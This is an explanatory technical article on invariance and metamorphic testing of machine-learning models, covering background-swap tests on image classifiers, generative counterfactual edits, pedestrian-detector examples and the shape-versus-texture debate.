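# Testing whether a model relies on input features it should ignore

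## What a test for irrelevant features is, and what its result can mean

An invariance test checks whether a machine-learning model depends on input features it should ignore. The tester changes one property of an input that has no bearing on the correct answer, such as the scenery behind a stop sign or the colour of a pedestrian's coat, and compares the model's output before and after. If the output stays the same, or close enough, the model passes on that input. Engineers run these tests on image classifiers, models that read X-rays and driving systems. For driving systems, the results can become part of the argument that a vehicle is safe enough for the road.

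This sort of evidence is needed because of how these models get their behaviour. In conventional safety-critical software, an engineer writes a requirement, a programmer writes code to meet it, and a reviewer can trace one to the other. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains why this doesn't work for a neural network. The network's behaviour comes from training data and is stored in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can read a weight as the implementation of a particular requirement. Test coverage is also less useful. Testers of ordinary software check that their test cases have run every part of the program, but any input to a neural network exercises all of its neurons to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, similarly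 told aviation authorities in September that requirements may not fully describe learned behaviour, and that this behaviour is inseparable from the data and the learning process behind it.

A reviewer can't tell from the code whether a pedestrian detector responds to people or to the pavements where people usually walk, but can change the pavement in the input and watch the output. Pavement would be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data without being a sound reason for it. A detector that responds to pavement shows unintended functionality, which is behaviour that no requirement specifies. ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles, includes a requirement about unintended functionality.

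### The formula, and why it needs no correct answer

Write f for the model, x for an input and T for the edit, for example one that replaces pavement with gravel. Let d measure the distance between two outputs, and let ε be the tolerance, the largest change that still counts as no change. The model passes on x if

d(f(x), f(T(x))) ≤ ε

For a classifier, d might be 0 when the two labels agree and 1 when they differ, with ε set to 0. For a model that steers a car, d might be the difference between two steering angles and ε a couple of degrees. The usual summary over a whole test set is the flip rate, the share of inputs whose output changes by more than the tolerance ε.

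Tian, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *To What Extent Do DNN-based Image Classification Models Make Unreliable Inferences?*, ran a test of this form on three classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each photograph that a classifier had labelled correctly, they painted everything outside the box around the object black, then grey, then white, and recorded a violation if the label changed for at least two of the three colours. NASNetLarge, the most accurate classifier, had 3,634 violations, about 9% of the images it had labelled correctly. MobileNet, the least accurate, had 6,622, or about 19%.

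The formula doesn't include the correct answer, which is a large part of its appeal. For many programs, nobody knows the right output for an arbitrary input, so testers can't mark the actual output right or wrong. This is called the oracle problem, and *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) still counts it as a major bottleneck in testing driving systems. Metamorphic testing, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998, avoids the problem by checking a relation between the outputs for two related inputs. Tian and colleagues illustrate it with a program that computes sines. Since sin(π + x) = −sin(x), a tester who doesn't know the sine of 2.7 can run the program on 2.7 and on 2.7 + π, and check that one result is the negative of the other. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) defines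 such a relation as a necessary property of a correct program, so a violation reveals an error. But satisfying the relation doesn't show that the program is correct, since a program that returns 0 for every x also satisfies it.

An invariance test is a metamorphic test that requires a model's output to stay the same, within a tolerance ε, when an irrelevant feature of the input changes. It needs no labels, so test inputs are easy to obtain. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) took unlabelled airline tweets, replaced one place name with another (Cuba with Canada, for example) and counted how often a sentiment model's prediction changed. The failure rate ranged from 6.4% to 20.8% across five models, and Google's commercial service at the time had the highest rate.

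### Why the tester edits the input

An easier alternative is to leave the inputs unchanged and look for a correlation in ordinary test data, such as whether the detector fires more often on images that contain pavement. The result can mislead in both directions. A sound detector will fire more often on images with pavement, because that is where the people are. An unsound one may show no correlation. Suppose a detector fires when exactly one of pavement and low sun is present, and low sun appears in half the images whether or not they contain pavement. The detector then fires on half the images with pavement and half the images without it, yet adding or removing pavement flips its output on every image.

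Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) introduced counterfactual invariance, the formal notion behind the edit, in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Let Z be the attribute, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had taken the value z and everything that Z does not affect had stayed the same. The model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every pair of values z and z′, apart from cases of probability zero. This is the pass condition with ε = 0, where the edited input stands in for the counterfactual one. Veitch and colleagues also show that, in unedited data, the output of such a model must be statistically independent of Z, in some cases conditional on certain other variables. A correlation that violates this pattern therefore rules out invariance, but finding no violation does not establish it.

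*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows that even such a clean analysis establishes little. For a model with a yes-or-no output, no set of independences in the data limits how often an intervention would flip the output. The paper's simplest example shows why. Suppose a detector fires on 10% of images with pavement and 10% of images without. If it would fire on exactly the same images whether or not the pavement was there, the flip rate is 0. If the images on which it fires with pavement are all different from those on which it would fire without it, the flip rate is 20%. The data are consistent with both rates and everything in between. For a detector that fires half the time, the possible range is 0 to 100%. The low-sun detector is adapted from another of the paper's examples.

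Fawkes and Evans also prove that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only functions exactly invariant to Z are those whose inputs Z does not influence. If Z influences every input, only a constant function is exactly invariant. Evening light changes every pixel of a photograph, so exact invariance to it may be impossible for any useful detector, in which case the test needs a tolerance above zero. But the result allows exceptions, and photographs could well be among them, because an outline often survives a change of light.

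### What should stay the same and what should change

The reasoning so far applies to irrelevant attributes, which are properties that should not affect the correct output. Dense fog is instead a degrading condition, because it removes information the model needs. If fog hides a pedestrian completely, the image is the same with or without the pedestrian, so no detector can be right in both cases, and requiring an unchanged output would mean requiring a guess. It is more sensible to require that the system notice the loss of information and respond safely. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, lists measures of this kind, including a check during operation that flags inputs unlike the training data, and a lower speed in certain weather. Light mist leaves most of a person visible, so whoever writes the test has to decide how dense the fog can get before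 the output is allowed to change.

Even when an attribute is truly irrelevant, passing an invariance test doesn't show that a model works, because a model that gives the same output for every input passes every such test. Veitch and colleagues trained one model under such a heavy penalty that it did this, and its accuracy on its worst group of examples was 0. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes night-time tests of automatic braking, in which a dummy in various clothes crossed the path of three 2023 cars travelling at 25 mph. On an unlit road with low beams, the Honda CR-V did not slow down whether the dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket or reflective strips, so its response was the same for all four.

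Testers therefore also need cases in which the output ought to change. Ribeiro and colleagues call these directional expectation tests. When they added phrases such as "You are lame" to a tweet, the sentiment score was not supposed to rise by more than 0.1. Google's service failed this test on 34.6% of the tweets. In addition to their background test, Tian and colleagues painted over the object itself, which should make the classifier either change its label or become less certain. They counted 1,392 violations across the three classifiers, including a photograph that ResNet101 still labelled as a goldfinch after the bird had been painted over.

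### An invented pedestrian detector

A made-up detector small enough for mental arithmetic shows how these tests interact. Its score is

0.6 × outline + 0.3 × pavement + 0.2 × evening light

and it fires when the score reaches 0.5. Outline is the visible share of a person's outline, from 0 to 1. Pavement and evening light are each 1 or 0. Only the outline is a sound reason to fire, and the other two terms are shortcuts.

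| Scene | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole person, pavement, daytime | 0.9 | fires, correctly |
| Whole person, no pavement, daytime | 0.6 | fires, correctly |
| Half-hidden person, pavement, daytime | 0.6 | fires, correctly |
| Half-hidden person, no pavement, daytime | 0.3 | misses the person |
| Nobody, pavement, daytime | 0.3 | silent, correctly |
| Nobody, no pavement, evening | 0.2 | silent, correctly |
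| Nobody, pavement, evening | 0.5 | false detection |

An invented pedestrian detector that draws a third of its score from the pavement can still have a label flip rate of 0% when a tester removes the pavement from daytime pictures of fully visible people. If the tester compared scores instead of labels, with a tolerance of 0.1, every picture would fail. If 5 pictures in 100 showed a half-hidden person, the label flip rate would be 5%, and each flip would be a miss. Burton's worked analysis of a pedestrian detector traces false positives to spurious correlations in the training data. In the invented detector, the pavement also raises the score when evidence of a real person is weak, so relying on it can also cause misses, the errors that can kill people.

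The false detection is harder to find. Adding either pavement or evening light alone to an image of an empty road at midday has no effect, but adding both raises the score to 0.5. Editing one attribute at a time will reveal this only if the test set already includes an image of an empty pavement in evening light, where removing either attribute stops the detection. Testing the combinations directly can take many more edits, since ten attributes that can each be present or absent make 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations.

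A directional test might edit a whole person out of an image of a pavement in the evening. The detector's score falls from 1.1 to 0.5, but it still reports a person. A tester who checks the label will catch this, whereas a rule like that of Tian and colleagues would miss it because it accepts reduced certainty as a sufficient response.

### What a pass depends on

A passed test supports the claim that a model does not depend on irrelevant features only if four conditions hold:

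1. The list of attributes contains what matters.
2. The edit changes only the attribute in question.
3. The edited input resembles what the real sensor would record.
4. The tester tried enough inputs for the claim made.

The list of attributes is the hardest of these to check, because a pass does not show whether an attribute was left out. In its standard braking test, IIHS dresses the dummy in a black shirt and blue trousers, and the CR-V was rated "advanced" in the night-time version. When the researchers varied the clothes, neither the CR-V nor the Mazda CX-5 slowed at all for a dummy with reflective strips on its limbs, at any level of road lighting. For a dummy in plain black, with the crosswalk lit to the recommended 20 lux, the two cars cut their speed by 39% and 84%. The third car, a Subaru Forester, stopped in time in every run but one, so the failure is not common to all braking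 systems. In the full account of the study, *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) suggest that the strips may break the human shape into segments, but they did not establish the cause. They also warn that a standard mannequin may encourage developers to design for that mannequin.

Checking that an edit changes only one thing is easier, but it requires inspecting the edited images. Tian and colleagues had two graduate students review 654 of the cases in which painting over the object had seemed to show that a classifier relied on features it should ignore. The students confirmed only 419. In 181 of the others, the photograph contained more of the same object outside the painted box, such as a second heap of sweets, so the classifier could reasonably keep its label. Faulty edits can also make a model look better than it is. *Background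 Invariance Testing According to Semantic Proximity* (Liao, Zhang and Chen, 2022) pastes objects onto new backgrounds and discards any background that already contains an object of the same class, because a classifier could otherwise pass by recognising the wrong object.

Changing only the feature under test can make an image less realistic. Tian and colleagues set realism aside and painted with flat colours because these add few new features. But no ordinary camera records a mouse on a perfectly black field, so a model may change its label because of the paint and not the missing background. The choice of colours also affected the results. When they repeated the test on the network VGG16 with 15 colours instead of three, the result changed for 1,716 of 35,634 images. The difference between what an image editor or simulator produces and what the real sensor would have recorded is called the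 reality gap. IIHS largely avoided it by putting real jackets in front of real cars, but did only 167 runs in all, where an image editor could have produced many thousands of pictures.

The number of inputs needed depends on the claim. Burton points out that test results support only an inductive conclusion about untested inputs, and that a lower target failure rate requires a more exact estimate. Even a large test can miss failures, because they cluster in particular kinds of input. The invented detector would pass the pavement test on ten thousand daytime pictures of fully visible people, but those passes would not reveal that it misses the half-hidden person.

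## Swapping the background in object recognition

Most photographs of an object split fairly cleanly into the object and its background, so a tester can combine objects and backgrounds from different photographs. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), with 450 test images per class, and traced the outline of each object with the GrabCut algorithm. In the Mixed-Same test set, each object sits on the background of another photograph from its own class. In Mixed-Rand, the background comes from a randomly chosen class. Only-BG-T contains no objects, because a repeated strip of background covers the place where each object was.

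The accuracies below are for two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image network. One was trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on photographs of the nine classes. Random guessing would score 11%.

| Test set | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Only-BG-T | 17.8% | 43.6% |

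The ImageNet-trained network's accuracy was 19.9 percentage points lower with random backgrounds than on the original photographs, and 13.9 points lower on Mixed-Same, where the background fits the object. Pasting leaves rough edges that could confuse a classifier whatever the new background shows, and both mixed sets have them. So Xiao and colleagues measured reliance on the background only by the difference in accuracy between the two sets, which they called the background gap. It was 6.0 points for this network and 14.3 points for the version trained on the nine classes. They suspected that ImageNet's finer classes or larger number of images explained the smaller gap, but their tests supported neither explanation.

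Accuracy is much lower in the worst case than on average. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background in the collection made a classifier name the background's class instead of the object's. A single insect background could make it label up to 52% of the other objects as insects. Training on randomly mixed images raised accuracy on Mixed-Rand by 17.3 points but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by some amount.

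Xiao and colleagues concluded that classifiers seem to rely on backgrounds more than people do. They didn't treat all such reliance as a fault, since people also use the scene when an object is blurred or distorted. So in a test, the background is irrelevant only when the object is clear enough to recognise. Xiao and colleagues also found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were better both at guessing the object from the background alone and at coping with a wrong background.

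These networks dated from 2020. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models, ranging from ResNet-50 to later designs and models that learned from images paired with text. They also replaced the choice between a matching and a random background with a scale of distance. The last layer of a classifier has a row of weights for each class, and related classes tend to have similar rows. They compared the rows in ten classifiers and averaged the results to rank how far each class is from every other. They then pasted objects from 918 classes into 1,137 scenes. An inpainting program, which fills a hole with plausible scenery, had already removed the original object from each scene. The distance of a pairing is the distance between the new object's class and the original object's class.

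Accuracy fell with distance for all 35 models, by roughly 9 to 19 points from the closest pairings to the farthest. These drops can't be compared with the 2020 gaps, because the classes, images and comparison are all different, but they show that later models still have the problem. Six representative models, choosing among 1,000 classes, averaged 13.3% accuracy on the scenes without any object. Some of that accuracy may come from traces of the object that the inpainting left or invented.

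The average decline in accuracy came mostly from nature backgrounds. With a smaller group of backgrounds, more often human environments, accuracy rose with distance. The curves also looked different when Bersch and colleagues measured distance by WordNet, a dictionary-like hierarchy of concepts, or by the similarity of the class names. So the decline follows visual relatedness as image models learn it, and a tester who ranks backgrounds by their everyday meaning may not find it.

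### Two relations that give a verdict on each image

Tian and colleagues check each photograph separately using two metamorphic relations, one for painting over the background and one for painting over the object. This helps a tester identify which answers relied on the background, which a gap between two averages can't do. When the object is painted over, the model may keep the same label only if it is less certain of it. Certainty here is the difference between the probability of the predicted label and that of the next most likely label.

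Among 18 ImageNet classifiers, NASNetLarge had the lowest violation rate on the background relation, about 9%, and MobileNet had the highest, about 19%. Violations of the object relation were rarer, at 0.6% to 2.0% of the correct answers, and NASNetLarge had the highest rate. Its results on both relations fit the 2020 finding that better classifiers get more information from the background and are also less easily misled by it. Three models that list every object in a photograph had higher violation rates on the background relation, 24% to 35%, but their whole list has to match, so losing one object is enough for a violation.

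The failures depended more on the classifier than on the photograph. Of the images that caused a violation of the background relation, 31.8% did so for only one classifier, and fewer than 2.7% did so for all 18. Images with small objects were the most likely to cause violations, and Tian and colleagues advise particular care when the object fills less than 30% of the image.

A violation is also a sign that the model may have misclassified the unedited photograph. When the analysis included images the model got wrong, NASNetLarge was right on 49.4% of the images that violated the background relation and on 88.4% of the others.

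The two students who had confirmed under two thirds of the sampled object violations accepted 96.4% of the sampled background violations. But they checked only whether the object was still whole in the edited image, so the doubt about the effect of the paint remains. Tian and colleagues had tried inpainting instead, but the program they used left part of a pitcher visible and took about 15 seconds per image.

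### Editing one word in a caption

Generative models have made more natural edits possible. A diffusion model makes an image by starting with random noise and removing a little of it at each of many steps, usually guided by a text description. In *LANCE* (2023), Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues used such a model to test image classifiers automatically. In one example, a classifier correctly labelled a photograph of a howler monkey with 98% confidence.

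A captioning model first describes the photograph in at least 20 words. One caption mentioned a black monkey sitting in a tree with green leaves. A language model then changes one thing in the caption, which can be the subject, another object, the background, an adjective, or the kind of image (a photograph might become a painting). In the monkey caption, it changed "green leaves" to "orange leaves". The language model was LLaMA-7B, which Prabhu and colleagues had trained further on about 600 examples of such edits.

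A text filter then removes edits whose new words are close in meaning to the class label, because those edits could change the correct answer. It also removes edits that barely alter the meaning.

To edit the image, the program first runs the diffusion process backwards to find the noise from which the model would regenerate the photograph. It then generates the image again from that noise with the edited caption. To keep the layout, it reuses some of the model's attention maps from the original for a fraction of the steps, and it tries several fractions because the right one depends on the edit. A second filter uses CLIP, a model that can compare images with texts, and keeps the result only if the image has changed in the same direction as the caption. The result is a counterfactual image, the same scene with one attribute changed. With orange leaves, the classifier's answer changed to "gorilla",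 with 75% confidence.

Prabhu and colleagues ran the pipeline on 50 photographs from each of 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers rely heavily on context. Accuracy fell from 79.9% to 74.0% for ResNet-50, from 56.3% to 48.3% for CLIP used as a classifier, and by 4.2 and 6.4 percentage points for two other networks. Edits to the background changed the classifiers' confidence the most.

These accuracy drops may understate the flip rate, because an edit can also turn a wrong answer into a right one, which offsets some of the losses in the average. For example, ResNet-50 labelled a boy hanging from a metal bar in a snowy playground as "ski", but correctly chose "horizontal bar" without the snow.

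Grouping similar edits also exposed patterns in the classifier's behavior that overall accuracy hides. In photographs of seat belts, replacing the car with a bus shifted the classifier's confidence in the right answer by an average of 31 points, although the vehicle was barely visible. A tester would be unlikely to think of listing that attribute. The method still can't test a feature that no caption would mention, such as a faint watermark.

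### Controlled changes to background, size, position and direction

*ImageNet-E* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses masks and numerical settings instead of captions, which give no control over how much something changes. It contains 11 versions of each of 4,352 animal photographs from 373 classes, for a total of 47,872 images. Each photograph has a mask marking exactly which pixels belong to the animal.

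To change the background, the program adds noise to the photograph and then removes it step by step. At each step it puts back the animal's pixels, with the matching amount of noise, so that only the surroundings change. A guiding term pushes the new background to be simpler or busier, where busyness is the total strength of all the spatial frequencies in the image. A third setting pushes it towards a background that misleads a classifier.

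To change the animal's size, position or direction, the program first removes the animal by inpainting. It then resizes, moves or rotates the cut-out and blends it into the empty scene during the same denoising process.

The table shows how many points of accuracy three models lost. On the original photographs, ResNet-50 scored 92.7% and the newer network ConvNeXt-B scored 96.4%. CLIP, which was not trained on ImageNet labels, scored 80.0%.

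| Edit | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit, noise added and removed | 2.0 | 0.7 | 4.9 |
| Simpler background | 7.3 | 3.8 | 11.6 |
| Busier background | 13.4 | 4.9 | 15.3 |
| Background meant to mislead | 29.9 | 16.5 | 36.1 |
| Animal shrunk to 5% of the image | 21.3 | 9.5 | 25.3 |
| Shrunk animal in a random position | 26.5 | 12.4 | 28.9 |
| Animal turned in a random direction | 25.1 | 13.0 | 21.6 |

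ConvNeXt-B lost about half as much as ResNet-50 on most edits. A ResNet-50 trained to withstand tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels lost 19.0 points on average over the ten edits, compared with 15.7 for the ordinary one, so passing a pixel-noise test is little evidence that a model can handle changed backgrounds.

Not every loss in the table is evidence of a shortcut. Shrinking an animal to a twentieth of the image removes pixels and detail, so it partly degrades the input, even though people can still recognise the animal. The set also contains no people, partly because the diffusion model drew them poorly, which is a gap for anyone who wants to test a pedestrian detector this way.

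### Which backgrounds to test

All of these methods leave open which backgrounds to try, and there are too many to try them all. Liao and colleagues object to picking at random because it gives an average that nobody can interpret. Suppose two classifiers each fail on a tenth of random backgrounds, one when a car is parked outside an unfamiliar shop and the other when the car is on the seabed. They get the same score, but only the first has a problem that matters on the road. The decline that Bersch and colleagues measured makes this worse, because a random sample mixes near and far backgrounds, and the same model will have lower accuracy on a sample with more far ones.

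In the 2025 conference version of their work, Liao and colleagues instead choose backgrounds related to the original scene. A scene-recognition model lists what it finds in the original photograph, such as sky and tree. Two keywords would match few backgrounds, so the method adds related ones from a graph of which things appear together. The weight of the link from A to B is the share of images containing A that also contain B. Sky and tree lead to earth, field road, botanic garden, vegetable garden and water, and a further step leads to things related to those. The tester then selects backgrounds that contain these keywords, checks that the result will look realistic enough, and pastes the object onto them. The tests used 32 backgrounds per object, from a library of 20,000 scenes with no objects of the classes under test.

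The results are shown in a plot instead of a single score. Each point represents two test images of the same object. Its coordinates are the two images' distances from the original, and its colour shows how much the model's response differed between them. The plot therefore distinguishes a model that is steady on familiar backgrounds but erratic on unfamiliar ones from a model that is erratic on both. Liao and colleagues show plots for four models with the same accuracy and the same worst-case accuracy. The plots differed so much that three practitioners failed two of the models, passed one and called the fourth borderline.

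To compare ways of choosing backgrounds, they had the three practitioners judge 250 models. They scored each method on neuron coverage, the share of a model's neurons that the test images activate, and on how well the practitioners agreed. An agreement score of 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Choice of backgrounds | Neuron coverage | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.68 | 0.38 |
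| Nearest to the original | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| Evenly spaced by distance | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Keywords chosen by CLIP | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Keywords from the graph | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Random backgrounds produced the most variety and the least agreement, because each new draw changes the picture that the practitioners judge. The nearest backgrounds gave almost perfect agreement but covered very little. The graph is a good compromise between the two, although its lead over CLIP's keywords is small. The experiment had no independent record of which models later failed on real photographs, so agreement among the practitioners that a model is safe doesn't show that they were right.

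### When the edit changes more than the background

If a tester changes the background and the label flips, that does not necessarily mean the model relied on the background, because the edit may have changed something else as well. A pasted dog keeps the light of its old scene, so a dog photographed at noon may appear in a street at night. Generated edits can change more. In Prabhu and colleagues' tests, changing "woman" to "lifeguard" also changed the person's apparent gender and made the body muscular, and changing "people" to "athletes" changed their apparent race. In photographs labeled "space bar", replacing the typewriter with a stapler removed the space bar itself.

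Swapping the background can also introduce extra objects. When Liao and colleagues tried a diffusion model for their backgrounds, the results included fish in the sea and an insect on a flower, both classes that the tested models had to recognise. Xiao and colleagues had avoided learned inpainting in 2020 for this reason.

Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, treat the problem as one of causal inference. To make a proper counterfactual image, the program first recovers from the photograph everything that the listed attributes don't determine, such as a person's identity. It then sets one attribute to a new value and generates the image again with everything else held fixed. In practice, strong guidance makes the requested change appear but may alter other details, while holding those details tightly can prevent the change. Rasal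 and colleagues reduce this conflict by adding a compact code for the image's high-level content, which stays fixed during generation. They also say that text alone often gives too little precision, and they name LANCE among the methods that depend on it.

They use three measurements to check an editor:

1. Ask for no change, and see whether the original comes back.
2. Make a change and reverse it, and see whether the original comes back.
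3. Have a separate model check that the requested change is there.

LANCE uses the first of these as its control. When Prabhu and colleagues passed the photographs through the editor with their captions unchanged, ResNet-50's accuracy stayed at 79.9% and no other model's accuracy changed by more than 0.4 points, so the generator alone doesn't cause the drop. But this control is weakest for big changes, such as a new background, where the effect was largest. Those changes work only if the editor reuses less of the original image, so an editor that reproduces a photograph perfectly can still disturb the object when it replaces the background. The Fréchet inception distance, the usual measure of statistical distance between two sets of images, was 13.6 for the reconstructions and 55.4 for the edited images. Some of that increase is the change the tester wanted, but the measure can't show how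 much.

Masks address the problem more directly because the program puts the object's own pixels back at every step. The control in ImageNet-E, which adds noise and removes it with no other edit, lowered most models' accuracy by one to two points. Li and colleagues call this negligible compared with the effect of the edits. That is fair for the large drops, but for the simpler background the control accounts for more than a quarter of ResNet-50's drop and about 40% of CLIP's. Subtracting the control's drop from the edit's, much as Xiao and colleagues did with Mixed-Same, gives a better estimate of the edit's effect. The masked images were also closer to ordinary photographs than the older pasted ones, with a distance of 15.6 from ImageNet against 35.0 for the nine-class set.

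Bersch and colleagues went back to pasting and controlled statistically for its side effects. They recorded each object's position and size and, for a separate sample of 30,000 images, how abrupt the seam around it was. Accuracy still fell with distance in all 35 models after they allowed for these factors. This is good evidence that the trend is real, though it doesn't rule out unrecorded side effects, such as mismatched lighting.

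Human ratings can reveal some problems that the statistics miss. In *ImageNet-BG*, Piekarek and Szyc (2025) paste objects onto real scenes, textures and plain colours, and publish human ratings of image quality with their test set. For LANCE, 15 people rated 50 edited images 4.2 out of 5 for realism and 4.5 for leaving everything else unchanged. Background edits got the lowest score for making the requested change, 3.3, because the editor sometimes altered the wrong part of the image.

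The same people found that the original label was still plausible for 95% of the images, which Prabhu and colleagues take as confirmation that their filters work. But if the other 5% no longer show the labelled object, they alone could lower a classifier's accuracy by up to five points, and ResNet-50 lost only 5.8 in total. The 5% is a rough figure because it comes from 50 images, and it could be much lower in the full set, but it is too close to the measured effect to ignore.

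None of these controls can show why the model's prediction changed on one particular photograph. A reconstruction or a regression corrects an average, so a tester has to look at the edited image itself. For the flat-colour test of Tian and colleagues, this inspection took the two students about 15 hours each, for some 2,350 cases.

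## Shape or texture: two tests of the same networks that disagree

Textures such as fur, bark and brickwork often predict the right label in training photographs, so a network may learn to recognise a cat by its fur and make little use of its outline. Researchers have disagreed since 2018 about whether networks do this, mostly over convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, which build up their answer from small patches of the image. Two influential experiments on these networks came to opposite conclusions.

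### A cat's shape with an elephant's skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, first showed silhouettes and line drawings to networks and people. The networks did much worse, but this was weak evidence that they rely on texture, because networks tend to do badly on any picture unlike their training images. The researchers therefore made images that still looked roughly like photographs but combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

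They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, clock and truck, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. The texture for an animal was usually a patch of skin or fur, and the texture for a manufactured object was many copies of it side by side, such as bottles. They used only pictures that all four networks in the study labelled correctly. They then used a style-transfer program to combine the layout of an object photograph with the surface statistics of a texture picture. This produced 1,280 images, five for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category. In the analysis, they left out the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category.

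Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second, then a burst of visual noise, and had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons. Their instructions didn't mention shape or texture and told them that no answer was wrong. The networks chose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which Geirhos and colleagues mapped to the same 16 categories. The score was

shape share = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

where n_s counts the answers that named the shape's category and n_t those that named the texture's. Answers that matched neither did not count.

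The shape share was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. ResNet-50 labelled a cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant, with 64% confidence. In a separate run, people told to ignore the shape and pick the texture still substantially preferred shape.

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that these networks classify mainly by texture, and suggested that texture was a shortcut that ImageNet allowed. To support this, they retrained ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which the styles of randomly chosen paintings replaced the original textures. Its shape share rose from 22% to 81%, and it became more robust to every kind of image distortion they tried except blur. Their conflict images became the standard test of whether an image network relies more on shape or texture.

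### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raised three objections to the conflict images. The texture pictures also contain colour and bits of outline. Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole image, background included, while the shape fills only part of it. And the icons that people clicked showed outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) had already supported the objection about backgrounds. With the texture behind the object faded to white in the same images, every model chose by shape more often.

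Burgert and colleagues used no conflicting cues. They took 800 photographs from 16 categories, weakened one cue at a time, and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept:

- **Global shape:** cut the photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffle the squares.
- **Local shape:** do the same with a 6 × 6 grid, which breaks up parts such as ears and wheels.
- **Texture:** apply a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but tries to preserve strong edges.
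- **Colour:** convert to greyscale.

They also measured what the edits did to the images. The bilateral filter removed about half of the fine detail and kept 74% to 86% of the edge structure, depending on the measure. Shuffling 36 squares left the fine detail untouched and kept only 15% to 21% of the edge structure.

Twenty people did the same task, choosing from an alphabetical list of names instead of from icons. The table shows what share of their original accuracy people and five of the twelve networks kept.

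| | Global shape removed | Local shape removed | Texture removed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

From this they concluded that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and depend mainly on local shape. Modern training more than doubled the performance ResNet-50 kept when local shape was removed, and CLIP's results were closest to people's. But a newer design does not guarantee improvement, as MobileNetV3 shows.

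Shuffling also creates seams between the squares, and the seams alone could confuse a network. To check this, Burgert and colleagues copied the seam lines from a shuffled picture onto the intact one. On an 8 × 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 54% with the seams alone and 7% with the squares shuffled. The seams therefore account for a good part of the loss but not all of it, so the local shape results probably overstate how much networks need local shape.

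The pattern was different outside everyday photographs. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch on five sets of aerial and satellite images, where removing texture reduced accuracy much more, presumably because repeating patterns identify things like fields and housing. Removing colour substantially reduced accuracy on most of five medical sets. That makes sense for stained tissue and skin, but the chest X-rays among them were already greyscale, so the finding about colour doesn't apply to X-ray classifiers.

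### Why both results can be right

The conflict test measures preference, meaning which cue decides the answer when shape and texture indicate different categories. The suppression test measures reliance, meaning how much accuracy the network loses without a cue. Preference and reliance can differ widely. For example, a hypothetical network might add 0.6 to a category's score if the texture matches and 0.4 if the shape matches, then output the category with the highest score.

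A network might add 0.6 to a class's score for matching texture and 0.4 for matching shape. For a cat with elephant skin, "elephant" gets 0.6 and "cat" gets 0.4, so the network always chooses the texture and its shape share is 0%. Yet it can recognize an ordinary cat from either cue alone. "Cat" gets 0.4 when the fur is smoothed away and 0.6 when the outline is scrambled but the fur is intact, and every other class gets 0.

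Some of the disagreement is also about what counts as texture. A network that recognises the outline of one bottle will also recognise a picture of many bottles. This ability counts as texture in the conflict test but as local shape in the suppression test, because shuffling small squares of the image destroys it. Burgert and colleagues suggest that the 2018 result may have reflected reliance on local shape rather than texture.

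The scoring method also affects the result. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a model that names the shape on 8% of images and the texture on 2% gets the same shape share as one that names them on 80% and 20%. When they let convolutional networks choose among all 1,000 classes, the networks named the shape's category on 4% of the conflict images and the texture's on 21%, on average. The other three quarters of the answers matched neither and would not count towards the shape share. When the networks could choose only from a preselected set of classes, the figures were 20% and 30%. Applying the shape-share formula to these averages gives 16% with all 1,000 classes and 40% with the preselected set, for the same networks and images.

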